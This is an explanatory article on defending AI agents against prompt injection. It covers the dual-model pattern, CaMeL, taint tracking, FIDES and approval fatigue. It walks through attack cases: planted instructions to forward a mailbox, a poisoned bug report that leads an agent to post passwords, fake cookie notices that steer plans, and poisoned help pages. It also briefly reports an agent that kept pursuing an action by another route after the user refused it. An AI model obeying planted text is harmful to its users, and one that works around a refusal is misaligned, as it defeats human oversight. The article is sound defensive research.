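The simplest defences take away private data, untrusted content or a way out before the agent starts work.

| Control | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: giving the agent only the access its task needs | Private data outside the task | An attacker can misuse the access that remains |
| Sandboxing the agent's tools | Private files and passwords elsewhere on the machine | Files inside the sandbox are still exposed, and the network may be open |
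| Limits on outgoing connections | Ways to send data out | A permitted service can carry the data |
| A separate session for untrusted reading | Untrusted content, from the session with private data | Text copied between sessions can bring the attack with it |

The security company Sophos reports that OpenClaw can sandbox each session's tool calls in a separate container, but that users have to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation calls the container "not a perfect security boundary". Another program, nono, has the operating system block access to sensitive folders and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory. Its makers designed it for developers' own computers, not for agents that run for long periods on remote machines.

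Limits on outgoing connections have to cover more than direct web requests. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, advised developers to let assistants show links and images only from approved sites, since either can carry data in its address. Even a strict list has gaps, because if a company's network allows email, a planted instruction can still make the assistant send data out in a plausible message (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

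Meta illustrates its Rule of Two with three agents, each giving up a different property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so the user must confirm every booking and payment. It may open web addresses that trusted sources return, but not ones it has composed itself. A research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, so it works in a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material from approved authors.

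An agent can also switch arrangements during a session. For example, it could research a question on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the web pages stays in the context window.

### Separating planning from reading

Willison's *dual-model pattern* keeps untrusted text away from the model that can act. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

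Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1` without showing it to that model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model has the controller display it. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mailbox, the only model that reads the instruction cannot delete anything.

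The privileged model may see the quarantined model's output only when software can check it completely, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. The summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website by hand.

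In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalized the idea into the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They thought general-purpose agents built on the language models of the time were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommended agents that can do only certain kinds of work.

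### CaMeL on one request

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If the quarantined model looks up an email address in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can make it return a different one. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes this flaw and presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system built to fix it. The following example is adapted from one in that paper, which Willison (2025) uses to explain the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

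Lena asks her assistant to send Bob the file he asked for in the meeting notes, which also contain his email address. Carl, an outside contractor, can edit the notes. The privileged model sees only Lena's request and writes the whole plan as a short program:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes("latest")
name = ask_reader("Which file did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
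document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The function `ask_reader` sends a question and the notes to the quarantined model, whose answer must have the stated type. Software called an interpreter runs the program line by line and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.

| Value | Trusted? | Who may read it | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
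| `notes` | No | Lena, Bob, Carl | Carl can edit them |
| `name` and `address` | No | Lena, Bob, Carl | Both came from the notes |
| `document` | No | Lena, Bob | Lena had shared the file with Bob, but a name from the notes selected it |

The interpreter checks a policy before sending the email. Suppose the policy requires the address to be in Lena's contacts and the recipient to have permission to read the file. If either check fails, the software asks Lena. The result depends on what Carl has done to the notes.

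| Carl's change to the notes | Address in contacts? | Recipient may read the file? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Bob gets the file |
| Adds an instruction to forward Lena's mailbox | Yes | Yes | Bob gets the file, and nothing else happens |
| Replaces Bob's address with a new one of his own | No | No | The software asks Lena |
| Replaces the file's name with that of Lena's salary records | Yes | No | The software asks Lena |
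| Replaces the file's name with that of an old draft Bob may read | Yes | Yes | Bob gets the wrong file |

The instruction to forward the mailbox fails because the plan doesn't include that step and the model that reads the notes can't add it. The false address would have worked against the dual-model pattern. The wrong draft gets past CaMeL too, because the policy restricts who can receive a file but can't check whether it's the file Bob wanted.

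Legitimate requests can also fail the checks. People often ask for a file because they can't open it, and the software would then have to ask Lena even if nobody had tampered with the notes.

The separation can also protect privacy. The quarantined model's job is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then never see the notes.

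### The rules of taint tracking

CaMeL's labels are a form of *taint tracking*, which means marking data from untrusted sources, and everything derived from it, so that software can restrict its use. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, state the rules formally. In simplified form, each value x has a label

ℓ(x) = (i, R)

where i is either trusted or untrusted, and R is the set of people who may read x. A value y computed from several others takes the most restrictive combination of their labels:

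ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ or i₂, whichever is less trusted; R₁ ∩ R₂)

So y is untrusted if any of its inputs is, and only people who could read every input may read y. This rule can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking the system, as in Microsoft's example of Alex, whose agent is answering email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

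The software allows an action only if the labels satisfy that action's policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- *Consequential actions:* the choice of tool and all the values passed to it must be trusted.
- *Confidentiality:* if an action sends x to a set of people S, then S must be a subset of R.

A strict version of the first policy would have blocked Lena's email every time, because Bob's address came from untrusted notes. The policy could be less strict and allow the email if the address is in her contacts.

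The labels track data as it moves between values, but they don't capture everything an agent's choices reveal. If an agent sends a harmless message only when a private file mentions a merger, the recipient learns something about the file even though no text from it left the system. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

A policy that examines one call at a time also can't easily express a rule about a whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The paper's system checks a CaMeL plan against such rules before any tool runs. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some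 safe plans.

### FIDES

Labels are hard to track inside a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterward counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks its consequential actions for the rest of the session.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model still sees trusted fields. It can pass variables to other tools or have a quarantined model answer questions about their contents. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't need a complete plan at the start, because it chooses each step after the previous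 one is done.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, by the researchers' count. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after reviewing them by hand. Across all their tests, the excluded cases included attacks that the policy had blocked and actions that it permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though attackers may still have influenced what the agent did.

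The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent finished when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the policy checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, this gain of 8 percentage points grew to 16 because o1 used the variables more reliably. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policy itself forbids.

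### What CaMeL costs in finished work

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support this claim for security, but CaMeL left most of the ordinary tasks unfinished. Each team in the table had built a competing system.

| Test | Attacks | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 succeeded | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *Agent-Sentry* (2026) | 99.3% blocked | 31% |
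| *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) | Not compared here | 18 of 48 (38%) |

SecureClaw finished 59 of the 97 tasks. Agent-Sentry finished 95% of its tasks and blocked 94% of attacks, taking 4.3 seconds per run, compared with 26.6 for CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most. Ma and colleagues have their own competing system, ROPE, which also tracks where data came from. In their AgentDojo tests, ROPE lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points.

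The test setup may explain part of CaMeL's low scores. Its planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it must know the output's format in advance, which AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave out. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), researchers have to add the formats before CaMeL performs reasonably, as its inventors did in their own tests. MCP servers don't have to specify output formats, so CaMeL would have the same difficulty with many real servers.

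Still, several teams found that systems completed far fewer tasks with these defenses, and strict policies seem to be a major cause. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes its low completion figure for CaMeL to the policy checks. It also reports that another system, TypeGuard, went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to completing 8 when its developers turned on similar policies.

### When the next step depends on the data

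A plan written in advance suits a request such as Lena's, where only the details are missing, but not a request to do everything on a to-do list, because the agent has to read the list to find out what to do. Requests of this second kind, which Ma and colleagues call *action-open*, are the most dangerous. A standard attack on an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 88% of the time on action-open requests and 43% on fully specified ones.

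Three defences that restrict an agent's actions, including ROPE, kept the rate at 11% or lower for every kind of request in AgentDojo. But two of them did so partly by limiting the agent to read-only tools on many action-open tasks, so it could read a to-do list, for example, but couldn't do most of what was on it.

How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues judged that the right steps depend on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

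FIDES can handle some of these cases by letting very little information through. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a calendar event if any recent email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text but not a free-text one. An attacker could still cause a false yes but could not add a new kind of action. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses a more general version of this idea, called endorsement, in which a programmer explicitly accepts certain untrusted data. Endorsement recovered many of the blocked tasks but weakened security somewhat.

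Another approach is to plan for every likely situation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planning model never receives the screenshots, so its program has to include steps for events such as a cookie notice appearing. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks.

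The researchers tested the defence on 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With the defence, the agent completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The paper's headline figure is 57%, but a user would get that result only with a way to identify the successful attempt. The defended agent used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step.

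### Who supplies the labels?

The guarantees of taint tracking hold only if the labels are right. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. But a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. Attacks get through if it marks too few fields as untrusted, but marking too many leaves the agent able to do very little.

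In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The model follows an instruction planted in a public report, reads a file of passwords and tries to post them as a comment. FIDES allows the agent to read the file but labels its contents private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment and refers it to a person for review.

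In this version, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool as trusted and its data as public. That default is convenient but risky, because one missing label removes the protection without any visible sign. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted instead.

MCP can also carry labels, in a field the protocol reserves for extra information. Microsoft and GitHub have added them as an option to GitHub's MCP server, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has experimental support for them. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. This would have stopped the attack that leaked private code through a public pull request. But private repositories can contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's error message that an employee pasted in, and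 the server would label that text as trusted.

Someone also has to write the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) proposes letting users set reusable, plain-language rules about the consequences of actions. It also notes that a permission given in advance may not fit a later situation.

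### False content in a permitted plan

An attacker who can't add an action to the agent's plan may still influence the actions already in it. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person, so it breaks no rule. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside email.

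Foerster and colleagues call a related attack *branch steering*. The agent's plans often include a step that finds and dismisses a cookie notice. When the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent followed its plan, clicked the notice and went to the attacker's website. Policies help less here than with email because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, but versions of their attacks got past both defences.

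CaMeL and FIDES therefore do little about retrieval poisoning, such as a scammer's phone number on a company's help page. But their labels record that the number came from an editable page, so a cautious policy could require a second source before the agent uses it for a payment.

### Approval by habit

Nearly all these systems ask the user whether to allow an action that a rule would otherwise block. In 2023, Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Meta lists users approving actions without checking them among the ways its Rule of Two can fail.

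The best available counts come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

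These figures show that approval often fails when something has gone wrong. They don't show what share of harmful requests people approve, because the sample consists of reports, which leave out the times a user refused and nothing happened. In the 80 cases, people had stopped reviewing requests altogether, which is a different problem from approving them carelessly.

A history of approvals is also poor evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, so the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

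Coding agents now offer ways to reduce approval prompts. Copilot and Codex let users approve an action once or for a whole session, and Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue. Broader permission saves effort, but it also covers actions that a planted instruction causes later in the session.

Taint tracking could make approval prompts rarer and more informative. Microsoft's design prompts the user only when an action fails a policy, and the prompt can show where untrusted data came from or who would gain access to private data. Alex would see that the reply would reveal sales figures to Marco, which is much easier to judge than a request to send an email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) extends this to actions that are harmless alone, with a screen that links a proposed action to the agent's earlier ones and shows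 their combined effect. But if strict labels cause a warning on every third email, users will probably approve those by habit too.
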